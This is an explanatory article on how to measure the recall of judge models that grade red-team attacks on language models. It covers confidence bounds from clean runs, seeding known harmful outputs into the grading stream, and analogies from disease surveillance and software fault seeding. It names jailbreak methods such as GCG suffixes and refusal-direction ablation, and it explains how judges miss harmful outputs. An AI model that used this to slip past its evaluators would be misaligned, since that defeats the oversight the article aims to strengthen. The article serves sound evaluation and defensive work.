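# Estimating judge recall by seeding known failures into red-team grading

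## What a clean red-team result means when a judge does the grading

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find out whether an attacker could get harmful outputs from it. Companies that build language models do this before release, and outside researchers do it afterwards. An exercise can yield thousands of outputs, more than a few people can read carefully, so testers usually have a second model, called the judge, label each output as a failure or as safe. The judge can also be a simple classifier or a person.

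Judges sometimes flag acceptable outputs and sometimes miss real failures. A false alarm does little damage, because a person who reads the flagged output can dismiss it. A missed failure isn't flagged, so it never appears in the report. If the judge misses enough of them, a model that fails regularly gets the same clean report as a model that never fails.

A judge's recall is the share of failures it flags. Testers can estimate it by mixing known harmful outputs into those the judge grades, or by having people review a sample of the outputs it passed. They can then use the estimate to work out how often the model might be failing undetected.

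### From prompt to attack success rate

A red-team exercise starts with a set of requests that the model should refuse, such as the 520 in a public collection called AdvBench. Testers send the requests unchanged or combine them with a jailbreak, which is any technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used all 520 requests to test two attacks on two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack, GCG, appends a computed string of characters to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal activity so that it stops refusing. The runs produced 2,080 outputs to grade.

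The crudest judge searches each output for refusal phrases and counts any output without one as a successful attack. Other judges are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, or general-purpose language models given written grading instructions. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier, 35 a prompted language model, 14 a list of refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, often in combination.

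*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the instructions for one such judge, StrongREJECT. The judge receives the request and the output and answers three questions: whether the model explicitly refused, how convincing the response was, and how specific it was, with the last two scored from 1 to 5. When unsure, the judge is told to give the higher score, which should reduce misses but add some false alarms. None of the questions is about harm. The prompt assumes that the request was harmful and that a convincing, specific answer would be harmful too.

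Scores on a scale need a cutoff before they yield a verdict. When Wan and colleagues applied a cutoff of 3 to one set of 1-to-5 scores, 4.6% of outputs counted as failures. With the same scores, the rate was 1.3% when only the maximum score counted as a failure, as in some published work.

In a careful exercise, people then read the flagged outputs and throw out the false alarms. The attack success rate, the headline figure in most red-teaming papers, is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Often nobody checks the flags, so every output the judge flagged counts as a success. Some testers also sample many outputs per prompt and count the prompt as broken if any of them fails, which greatly inflates the rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of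 working at least once in 392 tries. Counting each output once avoids this inflation and makes the judge's errors easier to see.

A clean result is a run with no confirmed failure, meaning no output that the judge flagged and a person then agreed was harmful. Developers publish results close to this. For example, the main refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses several thousand prompts in six languages, and a separate model judges whether Grok assisted or refused. The violation rate was 0.00, which is rounded to two decimals and could still include almost five flagged failures per thousand prompts. xAI gives no recall for the judge, so a reader cannot tell whether the rate is low because the model is safe or because the judge missed failures.

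### "Harmful" needs a definition first

A failure is an output that is harmful under the exercise's written criteria. Many exercises have no criteria of their own. Among the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, five developed a definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model and 23 gave none, with some overlap. When the judge supplies the definition, recall is meaningless, because there is no standard apart from the judge's own labels by which it could have missed a failure.

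In an example from the same paper, an attacker asks a model for a fake news story. The model replies with an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is untrue. A search for refusal phrases counts this reply as a failure because the model did not refuse, but a human reader may decide that it could not plausibly hurt anyone. The grading criteria alone determine whether a judge that passes the reply has missed a failure.

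Wan and colleagues fixed a criterion for their own labels in advance. On weapons or hacking, an output that supplies steps counts as a failure even if the steps would not work. On fake news, an output counts as a failure only if it has a plausible harmful consequence. One author labelled all 1,040 GCG outputs this way. The team treats the labels as a reference point rather than as ground truth, which seems right because an annotator who can tell whether code would run may have no idea whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

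Some widely reported clean results rest on a much narrower definition of failure. Anthropic reports that testers spent thousands of hours on its model Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI also found none for that model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it counts a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model could pass that test and still produce many harmful outputs. FAR.AI writes that the result is "not a certificate of safety", and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

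### Recall, specificity and precision in one table

Once the criteria are fixed, four counts cover all of a judge's correct and incorrect grades. The counts below come from the 1,040 GCG outputs that Wan and colleagues labelled. The judge is the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to classify outputs by whether they are clear instances of the harmful behaviour the prompt requested.

| | Failure (human label) | Safe (human label) | Total |
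|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Judge passes it | 21 | 986 | 1,007 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

- **True failure rate** is the share of all outputs that are failures, whether or not the judge notices: 48 of 1,040, or 4.6%.
- **Judge recall** is the share of failures that the judge flags: 27 of 48, or 56%. Other fields call it sensitivity or the true positive rate.
- **Specificity** is the share of safe outputs that the judge labels safe: 986 of 992, or 99.4%.
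- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are failures: 27 of 33, or 82%.
- **Unflagged failure rate** is the share of passed outputs that are failures: 21 of 1,007, or 2.1%.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because failures are rare and safe outputs mostly determine the score. The classifier agrees with the human on 97.4% of outputs, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 95.4%.

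The attack success rate mixes the two kinds of error. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the standard formula, which in the terms above reads:

expected reported rate = recall × true failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true failure rate)

For the HarmBench classifier, the reported rate is 3.2%, with 2.6% from real failures and 0.6% from false alarms. The true rate is 4.6%. If people check the flagged outputs and remove the false alarms, the reported rate falls to 2.6%, which is further from the truth because the false alarms had offset some of the misses. This check improves precision but not recall, since nobody reads the 1,007 outputs that the judge passed.

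All of these figures would change under different criteria. Of the 21 failures that the classifier missed, at least 14 were answers to misinformation requests such as fake news or fake reviews. A red team that left misinformation out of its criteria would count at most seven misses on the same outputs with the same judge.

### Two ways a clean result can mislead

A result can be clean because the attacks never drew out the failure. A different prompt, a longer conversation or a more persistent attacker would have produced a harmful response, but nobody tried it, so the judge had nothing to catch. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test, which the company called saturated. Before the company added mitigations, the same model refused only 77.8% of the time on a different set of 49 malicious prompts, each run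 ten times with the tools of Anthropic's coding product.

Later outside audits can differ even more from a developer's own results. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that, under a broad set of jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later estimated that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain FAR.AI tested. The first figure is a compliance rate and the second is the cost of developing an attack. SpaceXAI also uses a separate grader model to judge refusals, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the gap comes from weaker attacks in SpaceXAI's tests and how much, if any, comes from failures the grader missed.

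Whether a red team gets a clean result also depends on how many attempts it makes. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to the model's responses. With extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 10% of the time. A red team that made 100 independent single attempts at the 0.3% rate would see no failures about 74% of the time, even with a perfect judge.

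A clean result can also occur because the judge missed failures that the attacks did elicit. The harmful outputs are then in the logs, labeled "safe". Judge recall measures only this kind of miss. A red team that raised its judge's recall from 50% to 100% would find every failure in its logs but learn nothing about prompts it had never sent. The true failure rate also describes the model only under the prompts and attacks that the testers used.

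Developers sometimes vouch for their judges. When Anthropic tested attacks on its browser agent, it used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade whether each attack had succeeded. It described this grader as prone to false positives but with "near-perfect recall". A clean result means more from a judge that raises false alarms than from one that misses successful attacks. But Anthropic gave no figure for the judge's recall, and how much reassurance a clean result offers depends heavily on that figure.

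### Twenty failures in a thousand outputs

Suppose a red team collects 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are failures, and the judge catches each failure with probability 0.06, independently of the others. The probability that the judge misses all 20 is 0.94^20, or about 29%. The red team would therefore report no confirmed failures in more than a quarter of such exercises, even though the model fails on 2% of outputs.

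The report could still look careful. If the judge had the same specificity as the HarmBench classifier, it would also flag about six of the 980 safe outputs. Reviewers would read those outputs and correctly dismiss all the flags. The report would then describe 1,000 attacks, a handful of flags, human review of every flag and zero failures.

If 20 of the 1,000 outputs are failures, a judge with a recall of 0.65 has a 0.35^20 chance of missing them all, which is less than one in a billion. A clean result from that judge would therefore practically rule out 20 failures. It would be much weaker evidence against two failures, because the judge would miss both about 12% of the time. We can find the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows by working backwards from the result and the judge's recall.

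This calculation assumes that the judge misses each failure independently, but real misses tend to cluster. Under the labels of Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of 26 failures by Llama-3 but only 5 of 22 by Llama-2, and the misinformation requests account for most of the difference. In an extreme case, a judge might catch every failure in 65% of harm categories and none in the other 35%. Its average recall across categories would still be 0.65. If all 20 failures fall in one category, and every category is equally likely, the chance of a clean result is 35%, higher than for the judge with a recall of 0.06.

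### Seeding and re-review

Testers cannot calculate a judge's recall from a clean run alone, because the run contains no confirmed failures. They can estimate it by seeding, which means mixing outputs that people have already confirmed as failures into the grading stream and recording the share that the judge flags. This seed recall stands in for the judge's recall on real failures, so the seeds need to resemble the failures that the model would actually produce. Alternatively, people can re-review a sample of the outputs that the judge labelled safe. This estimates the unflagged failure rate directly and needs no artificial material, but a small sample may miss the failures if they are rare. In the example above, if the judge flagged none of the 20 failures, a random sample of 100 passed outputs would contain about two of them, and a sample of 20 would most likely contain none.

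## How judge recall changes the upper bound on the failure rate

A clean result limits how often the model can be failing, and the limit loosens as the judge's recall falls. Let p be the true failure rate, r the judge's recall and n the number of outputs. An output becomes a confirmed failure if the model fails, which has probability p, and the judge then flags the failure, which has probability r. Each output therefore has a probability pr of becoming a confirmed failure. If the outputs are independent, the chance that none of them does is

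(1 − pr)^n

The judge's specificity is absent from this expression because reviewers dismiss the false alarms.

Testers who want an upper bound at 95% confidence look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. Writing α for the 5% and solving (1 − pr)^n = α for p gives

p ≤ (1 − α^(1/n)) / r

If a perfect judge finds no failures in n outputs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, puts the failure rate below 0.57%. If the judge has recall r, the bound becomes 3/(nr). With a recall of 0.06, the same 520 clean outputs allow a failure rate of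 up to about 9.6%.

| Outputs, none a confirmed failure | Recall 1 | Recall 0.9 | Recall 0.65 | Recall 0.3 | Recall 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.28% | 4.54% | 9.84% | 49.2% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.64% | 0.88% | 1.91% | 9.57% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.33% | 0.46% | 1.00% | 4.99% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.23% | 0.50% | 2.49% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.033% | 0.046% | 0.10% | 0.50% |

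The product nr works as an effective sample size. At a recall of 0.06, 520 outputs give the same bound as about 31 outputs graded by a perfect judge, and it takes about 8,700 outputs to match a perfect judge's bound from 520. When nr is below about 3, the bound exceeds 100%, so the clean result doesn't rule out any failure rate.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so a model with a bound of 9.6% might never fail. If reviewers confirm a few failures, testers can replace the formula's numerator with the exact binomial upper limit for that number of failures and again divide by r.

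The derivation assumes that the outputs are independent, that a single recall figure applies to whatever failures the model produces, and that reviewers confirm every real failure the judge flags. Real exercises tend to depart from all three assumptions.

### Failure rates that a clean result can rule out

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose that a model fails either at some rate p or at half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. With 520 prompts and p at 0.1%, a clean result is about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is very weak evidence. With p at 1%, it is nearly 14 times as likely.

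Two theorems follow from this ratio. Let N be the largest number of independent trials that testers can afford, and k the factor by which they want a clean result to shift the odds. When the two candidate rates are p and p/2, the boundary sits at roughly

p_min ≈ 2 ln(k) / N

A feasible number of trials can make a clean result strong enough for any rate above the boundary, but not for rates below it, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials and a modest target of k = 2, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 72,000 outputs. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, falls below the boundary, since nobody has good base rates. If a category does, a larger benchmark won't help and the case for safety has to come from other evidence.

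Both theorems concern the rate at which the scoring rule registers failures, which can be far below the rate at which the model fails. Kaur notes in passing that a more sensitive judge could lift a category above the boundary. When reviewers remove the false alarms, the registered rate is pr, the true failure rate times the judge's recall, so the boundary for the true failure rate is p_min/r. A recall of 0.06 raises that boundary from one failure in 72,000 outputs to one in about 4,300. Recall has just as large an effect on ordinary benchmarks. In the 520-prompt example with p at 1%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of nearly 14 if the judge is perfect, but by a factor of only 1.17 if its recall is 0.06.

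The same adjustment applies when planning how many outputs to grade. If the model fails 1% of the time, keeping the chance that the judge flags no failures below 5% takes 299 outputs with a perfect judge, about 460 with a recall of 0.65, and about 5,000 with a recall of 0.06. If the model fails 0.01% of the time, it takes about 30,000 outputs with a perfect judge and about 500,000 with a recall of 0.06. The larger number is five times the number of trials that Kaur treats as feasible.

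Kaur's reporting template includes a figure close to recall, the rate at which the procedure elicits harm from a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. That rate depends on both the attack and the judge, so a low figure could mean that either is weak. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the rate. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

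### When recall is itself an estimate

Testers never know r exactly and can only estimate it from the seeds. If the judge flagged 48 of 60 seeds, the observed recall is 0.80, but the true recall could well be lower because the judge may have caught more of those 60 by chance. Putting 0.80 into the formula would ignore that possibility.

A simple remedy is to split the 5% error allowance, using half for the zero count and half for a lower confidence limit on recall. For 2,000 outputs with no confirmed failure and α = 0.025, the numerator of the formula is 0.184%. If the judge caught 48 of 60 seeded failures, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) lower limit on recall is about 0.68 at 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.184% by 0.68 gives an upper bound of about 0.27% on the failure rate. If recall were known exactly, the full 5% could go to the zero count, and the bound would be 0.15% for a perfect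 judge or 0.19% for a judge with recall of 0.80.

The resulting bound can be too low for only two reasons. Either the run found no failures even though the chance of that was 2.5% or less, or the seeds overstated the judge's recall, which also has a probability of at most 2.5%. The chance that at least one of these happened is therefore at most 5%, whether or not the two are related. Testers can split the 5% unevenly if they choose the split before they see the results. Allotting 4% to the zero count and 1% to recall lowers the bound slightly, to about 0.25%.

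The upper bound on the failure rate depends on the number of seeds as well as the share of them that the judge catches. All the bounds below are for 2,000 clean outputs with an even split.

| Seeds flagged | Seed recall | Lower limit on recall | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.42% |
| 48 of 60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.27% |
| 480 of 600 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.24% |
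| 60 of 60 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.20% |

Increasing the number of seeds from 10 to 60 lowers the upper bound by more than a third, while increasing it from 60 to 600 lowers the bound by about a tenth. After the first several dozen seeds, collecting more outputs or improving the judge is more useful than adding seeds.

Testers must also measure recall on seeds they did not use to choose the judge or its prompt. If they try several judges or prompts on the same seeds and report the best score, they will overstate the chosen judge's recall. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about human-labelled data in general in *Noisy but Valid*, and advise choosing the judge on a separate set.

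### Bayesian bounds, and recall known only as a range

A Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of recall, whereas the split method uses a single pessimistic value. Suppose testers start with uniform priors, which treat every failure rate and every recall as equally likely. If the judge then catches 48 of 60 seeded failures and flags none of 2,000 test outputs, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 0.19%. This bound is well below the split method's 0.27% and almost the same as the bound for a recall of exactly 0.80.

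The lower figure depends on the prior. With a perfect judge, 2,000 clean outputs give a bound of 0.15% under a uniform prior and 0.096% under the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near zero. With hundreds of observed failures, the two priors would give nearly the same bound, but a clean run has none, so the choice of prior matters considerably. The exact bound is conservative, but it keeps its 95% guarantee whatever the true values of p and r. It seems the better headline figure for a safety claim, with a Bayesian figure alongside if the testers state the prior.

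Sometimes testers know recall only roughly, perhaps from earlier work with a similar judge. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if recall is at least *a*, the failure rate is at most the flag rate divided by *a*. For a judge that gives yes-or-no labels, no tighter upper bound is possible without further information. The bound for a clean run therefore uses only the lowest recall in the range. If recall is between 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the bound for 2,000 clean outputs is 0.30%. If the range extends down to zero, there is no upper bound.

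Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also prove that without any restriction on the judge's accuracy, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with the labels. Adding more judges does not change this, because language models share training data and methods and can miss the same failures. A unanimous "safe" from five models of unknown recall therefore puts no limit on the failure rate.

Testers can't use a judge's precision in place of its recall to put an upper bound on the failure rate. If they know that 82% of the judge's flags are real failures, they can multiply the flag rate by 0.82 to remove the false alarms. Formally, though, a minimum precision gives only a lower bound on the failure rate, and that bound is zero when the judge flags nothing.

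Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a range for recall differently. They find the most likely failure rate while keeping the judge's recall and false-alarm rate within intervals computed from human labels. By default these are 75% intervals, so 48 of 60 would confine recall to between about 0.73 and 0.85. The constraint stabilizes the estimate when labels are scarce, and it cut the mean squared error by up to roughly 9% compared with other methods that do not divide the outputs into groups. But the method is designed to estimate the failure rate, and a clean run needs an upper bound on it. When the only labelled data are seeds and no flag survives review, the most likely failure rate is zero for any recall in the range. A 75% interval is also too narrow to support a claim at 95% confidence.

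### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Most recent work on judge error starts from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The expected reported rate, as set out earlier, is a mixture of caught failures and false alarms. Solving that equation for the true failure rate gives

p = (R + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

where R is the share of outputs that the judge flags and s is its specificity. The HarmBench classifier flagged 3.17% of the 1,040 outputs that Wan and colleagues labelled, with a recall of 0.5625 and a specificity of 0.994. The formula turns this into 4.6%, the rate under the human labels. It has to come out right here, because the recall and specificity come from the same outputs. The useful case is the one where testers measure the judge on a small labelled set and then correct its flag rate on a large unlabelled one.

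The corrected rate is unreliable when the judge is poor. The denominator, r + s − 1, is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and harmful outputs at the same rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, emphasises that the variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples it.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the same classifier flagged only 2 of 1,000 outputs and nobody checked them, the corrected failure rate would be −0.73%, because its false alarms alone should produce more than two flags. Analysts usually round this up to zero. If reviewers do check the flags, s is effectively 1 and the formula becomes R/r, where R now counts only confirmed flags, so a run with no confirmed failures gives an estimate of zero whatever the judge's recall.

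Everything therefore depends on the interval around the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive one from this approximate variance:

[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − p)² s(1 − s)/m_s + p² r(1 − r)/m_f] / (r + s − 1)²

Here m_f and m_s are the numbers of known failures and known safe outputs used to measure the judge. The first term comes from the limited size of the run, the second from uncertainty about specificity, and the third from uncertainty about recall. Under a normal approximation, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

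With no flags and a specificity of 1, all three terms are zero. The interval then runs from zero to zero whether the run had 20 clean outputs or 2,000, even though neither number can prove that the model never fails. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding imaginary observations before computing the interval. They add about 1.9 flags to the run, plus one correct and one incorrect label to each of the two calibration groups.

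The adjustment works much better, but when the estimated failure rate is near zero, the upper bound still depends on details that should hardly matter. For example, if the judge flags none of 2,000 outputs, catches 48 of 60 seeds, and passes all 60 safe outputs it is tested on, the adjusted interval ends at about 1.9%. If it passes all of 1,000 safe outputs instead, the interval ends at about 0.30%. Specificity should not affect the bound when there are no flags to explain.

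Fixing the specificity at 1 solves that problem, but the interval still hardly responds to the number of seeds. This is because the variance multiplies the uncertainty about recall by p², which is tiny when the estimated failure rate is close to zero. The interval's upper end is 0.30% with 48 of 60 seeds caught and 0.33% with 8 of 10, while the exact bound rises from 0.27% to 0.42%. A normal approximation describes the uncertainty near the estimate, but the bound depends on failure rates well above it, where the judge's recall matters a lot. None of this is a flaw when the method is used as Lee and colleagues intended, to correct accuracy scores of 30% or 90%.

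### Testing whether the failure rate is below a threshold

Feng and colleagues pose the problem as a certification decision. The tester names a maximum tolerable failure rate t and assumes that the model exceeds it unless the data show otherwise. If f is the judge's false-alarm rate, a model that fails at exactly the rate t should produce a flag rate of

t′ = f + (r − f)t

The tester certifies the model if the observed flag rate is below a critical value, which for a 5% error rate is

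c = t′ − 1.645 × √[t′(1 − t′)/n + t² r(1 − r)/m_f + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m_s]

The terms under the square root again account for the size of the run, recall and false alarms. Fewer labelled outputs make the critical value stricter, as they should.

The difficulty is again the normal approximation. With the same 2,000 clean outputs and 48 of 60 seeds, and f at zero, the test would certify that the model fails less than 0.171% of the time. But a model that fails at exactly 0.171%, graded by a judge with a recall of exactly 0.80, produces a clean run 6.5% of the time. If the judge's recall is really 0.68, which is consistent with the seed results, that probability rises to nearly 10%. Both figures exceed the promised error rate of 5%. If we ignore the small recall term, the test uses 1.645², or about 2.7, in place of the 3 in the rule of three. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation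 may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson limits instead.

Their experiments mostly concern more common failures. In the main simulation, the threshold is 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They prove that using the judge beats testing on the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough, and that a safer model requires a better judge. Part of the reason is that they measure recall on the failures that appear in the human-labelled sample. If the model fails 1% of the time, 100 labels contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate recall. Seeding avoids this problem because testers can add as many known failures as they like.

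Because every seed is a failure, some otherwise attractive methods can't be used. One is prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's flag rate and subtracts the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, but they assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the whole. In the running example, the judge's average error on the seeds is −12/60, so prediction-powered inference would turn a flag rate of zero into an estimated failure rate of 20%. The Rogan–Gladen correction and the bound above use the seeds only to measure recall, so it doesn't matter that all the seeds are failures.

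### Proving that a herd is free of disease

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades. A country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of an infection, although it cannot test every animal and its test misses some infected ones. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe the usual approach. Officials choose a low prevalence, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely the programme would be to find the infection if it were present at that level. They call this probability the surveillance sensitivity. For n independently chosen animals from a large population it is

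1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)^n

The part after the minus sign is the expression for a clean red-team run, with infected animals in place of failures and the test in place of the judge. Most programmes also assume perfect specificity, for the same reason that a careful red team can: when an infection is rare, vets investigate every positive animal until they confirm the infection or rule it out. Meletis and colleagues caution that the assumption may fail where nobody runs confirmatory tests. For that situation, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) points to a method by Cameron and Baldock that calculates how many positive results a sample can contain before officials must stop claiming that prevalence is below the design level. A red team that does not check its flags could use the same calculation.

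Epidemiologists then ask how probable it is that the herd is free of the infection, given that the programme found nothing. Red-team testers might similarly start by considering it equally likely that the model never fails or that it fails 0.2% of the time. If recall is 0.68, a run of 2,000 outputs would expose the failing model with probability 93%, and a clean result raises the probability that the model never fails from 50% to 94%. If recall is 0.06, the run would expose the failing model only 21% of the time, and a clean result raises the probability that the model never fails from 50% to only 56%.

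Malaria surveillance shows the problem with counting cases without checking how thoroughly anyone searched for them. The World Health Organization's standard for elimination requires three consecutive years without a locally acquired case and an assessment of the health system. *Freedom from infection* (Nelli, Surendra and colleagues, 2024) examined 36 months of records from 46 health facilities in two Indonesian districts, Magelang and Kulon Progo. The facilities saw 596,264 patients with fever, tested 66,429 of them and found 143 cases of malaria.

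One clinic, facility 39, reported no malaria in three years. It saw an average of 337 fever patients a month but tested only one or two, so its zeros came from 36 to 72 tests among about 12,000 patients. Even if the tested patients were typical and the test was perfect, the exact form of the rule of three would give an upper bound of 4% to 8% on the share of fever patients with malaria. Nelli and colleagues fitted a model that estimates infections and detection together. Its estimates for the clinic's area fluctuated between 0 and 150 infections per 10,000 people, and the probability of freedom from malaria never became reliably high. Facility 8 also reported no cases, but it tested large numbers of patients throughout, and its estimated probability of freedom approached 1 within a few months.

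Case counts alone would not distinguish these two clinics. Confusing the two situations has had consequences nearby. Magelang gained malaria-free status in 2014, resources and testing then declined, and a significant outbreak followed within a year.

The analogy is imperfect because the clinic's staff knew how many patients they had not tested. A judge labels every output, so its records look complete even if its recall is close to zero.

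### Dependent outputs, borrowed recall and reviewers' mistakes

Cattle in the same herd tend to share infections, so testing 50 animals from one farm reveals less than testing one animal on each of 50 farms. Stevenson gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective number of independent animals.

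Red-team outputs cluster in the same way around prompts and templates. Kaur calculates that clusters of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. If the 2,000 outputs in the running example came from 80 prompts sampled 25 times each, they would be equivalent to about 590 independent outputs, and the bound would rise from 0.27% to roughly 0.9%. This is a rough adjustment, and Kaur recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. In the more extreme case of an adaptive attack, an expert's hundred messages count as one trial because each depends on the reply to the last.

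Published results do not always make the unit clear. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur cites, 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not include the number of those that were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

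Seeds can also overstate recall if the judge finds them easier than the model's own failures. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact error that results when testers measure a judge on one set of material and apply the figures to another. With perfect specificity, their formula reduces to

corrected rate = true rate × (actual recall / measured recall)

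An upper bound based on the measured recall is off by the same factor, which can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of judges that decide whether a web agent has completed its task. One judge recognised 84% of the successes among the shortest third of the agents' records but 18% among the longest third. If a judge's recall for harmful outputs fell by as much, a bound calculated from short seeds would be too low by a factor of 4.6 for long outputs.

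Reusing one recall figure for several models carries the same risk. Fiedler had two language models answer biology questions and measured how well a third, Mistral Large, could tell right answers from wrong ones. Youden's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. With one set of calibration figures for both, the corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A developer that measures its judge's recall on last year's model and keeps the figure for this year's also assumes that the judge performs equally well on both.

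Reviewers can also miss failures. If they wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real failures that the judge flags, they confirm only 0.9r of all failures, and the bound in the running example rises from 0.27% to 0.30%. Testers can account for this by sending the flagged seeds to reviewers without identifying them as seeds, and counting a seed as caught only if a reviewer confirms it.

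## How to seed known failures into a grading stream

Software engineers planted known errors to measure their testing decades before anyone red-teamed a language model. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the idea in the early 1970s. One member of a test team deliberately inserts errors into a program, and the others search it without knowing what that person added. If the planted errors are as easy to find as the real ones, the team will find about the same share of each. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the resulting estimate, which amounts to

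estimated number of real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

Suppose the team plants 100 errors, then finds 70 of them along with 14 real ones. The estimated total is 14/0.70, or 20 real errors, so about six remain undetected.

Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula gives zero when the team finds no real errors, whatever share of the planted ones it caught.

Mills offered a confidence figure for such cases. A US National Bureau of Standards report on software testing sets it out. The team claims that the program has at most E real errors, plants S more, and tests until it has found every planted one. If it has found no more than E real errors by then, its confidence in the claim is

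S / (S + E + 1)

For a claim of no errors, 10 planted errors give 91% confidence and 49 give 98%. These percentages are the chance that testing would have exposed a single remaining error, although Pfleeger describes them as the probability that the program has none. If one real error sits among S planted ones and all are equally easy to find, each of the S + 1 is equally likely to turn up last. The team misses the real error only if it is the last, so the chance of finding it is S/(S + 1).

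The figure can't be the probability that the claim is true, because it can be lower for a weaker claim. With 100 planted errors and no real ones found, the figure is 99% for the claim that there are no real errors, but only 90% for the claim that there are at most ten. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) later showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for the method.

Red-team testers can't follow Mills's procedure to the end, because a judge normally grades each output only once and never finds the seeds it missed. Pfleeger cites a 1974 modification for teams that stop early. Under it, the confidence in a claim of no errors is the number of planted errors found divided by S + 1, where S is the number planted. With 48 of 60 found, that is 79%, which is nearly the same as the 80% recall and doesn't limit how often a model fails. Testers therefore use the seeds only to estimate recall, then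 use a lower limit on recall to calculate the upper bound on the failure rate.

### The protocol

1. Collect candidate seeds that appear to be failures under the exercise's written criteria, and cover every harm category and attack style in the run. Leave out any output that helped to choose the judge or write its prompt.
2. Have several reviewers label each candidate independently, without seeing any judge's verdict. If they disagree, have them discuss the case and settle it. Discarding every disputed case would leave only the obvious failures, which the judge probably finds easiest too.
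3. Give each seed the same fields, formatting and approximate length as the rest of the stream, along with a prompt that could plausibly have produced it.
4. Assign the seeds ordinary identifiers, and keep the list of seeds where neither the judge nor the reviewers can see it.
5. Insert the seeds at random positions and grade them with the same judge prompt, settings and batch size as everything else. The proportion of seeds matters too if people do the grading, because it can change how they work.
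6. Record what happened to every seed, including those for which the judge returned an error or nothing at all.
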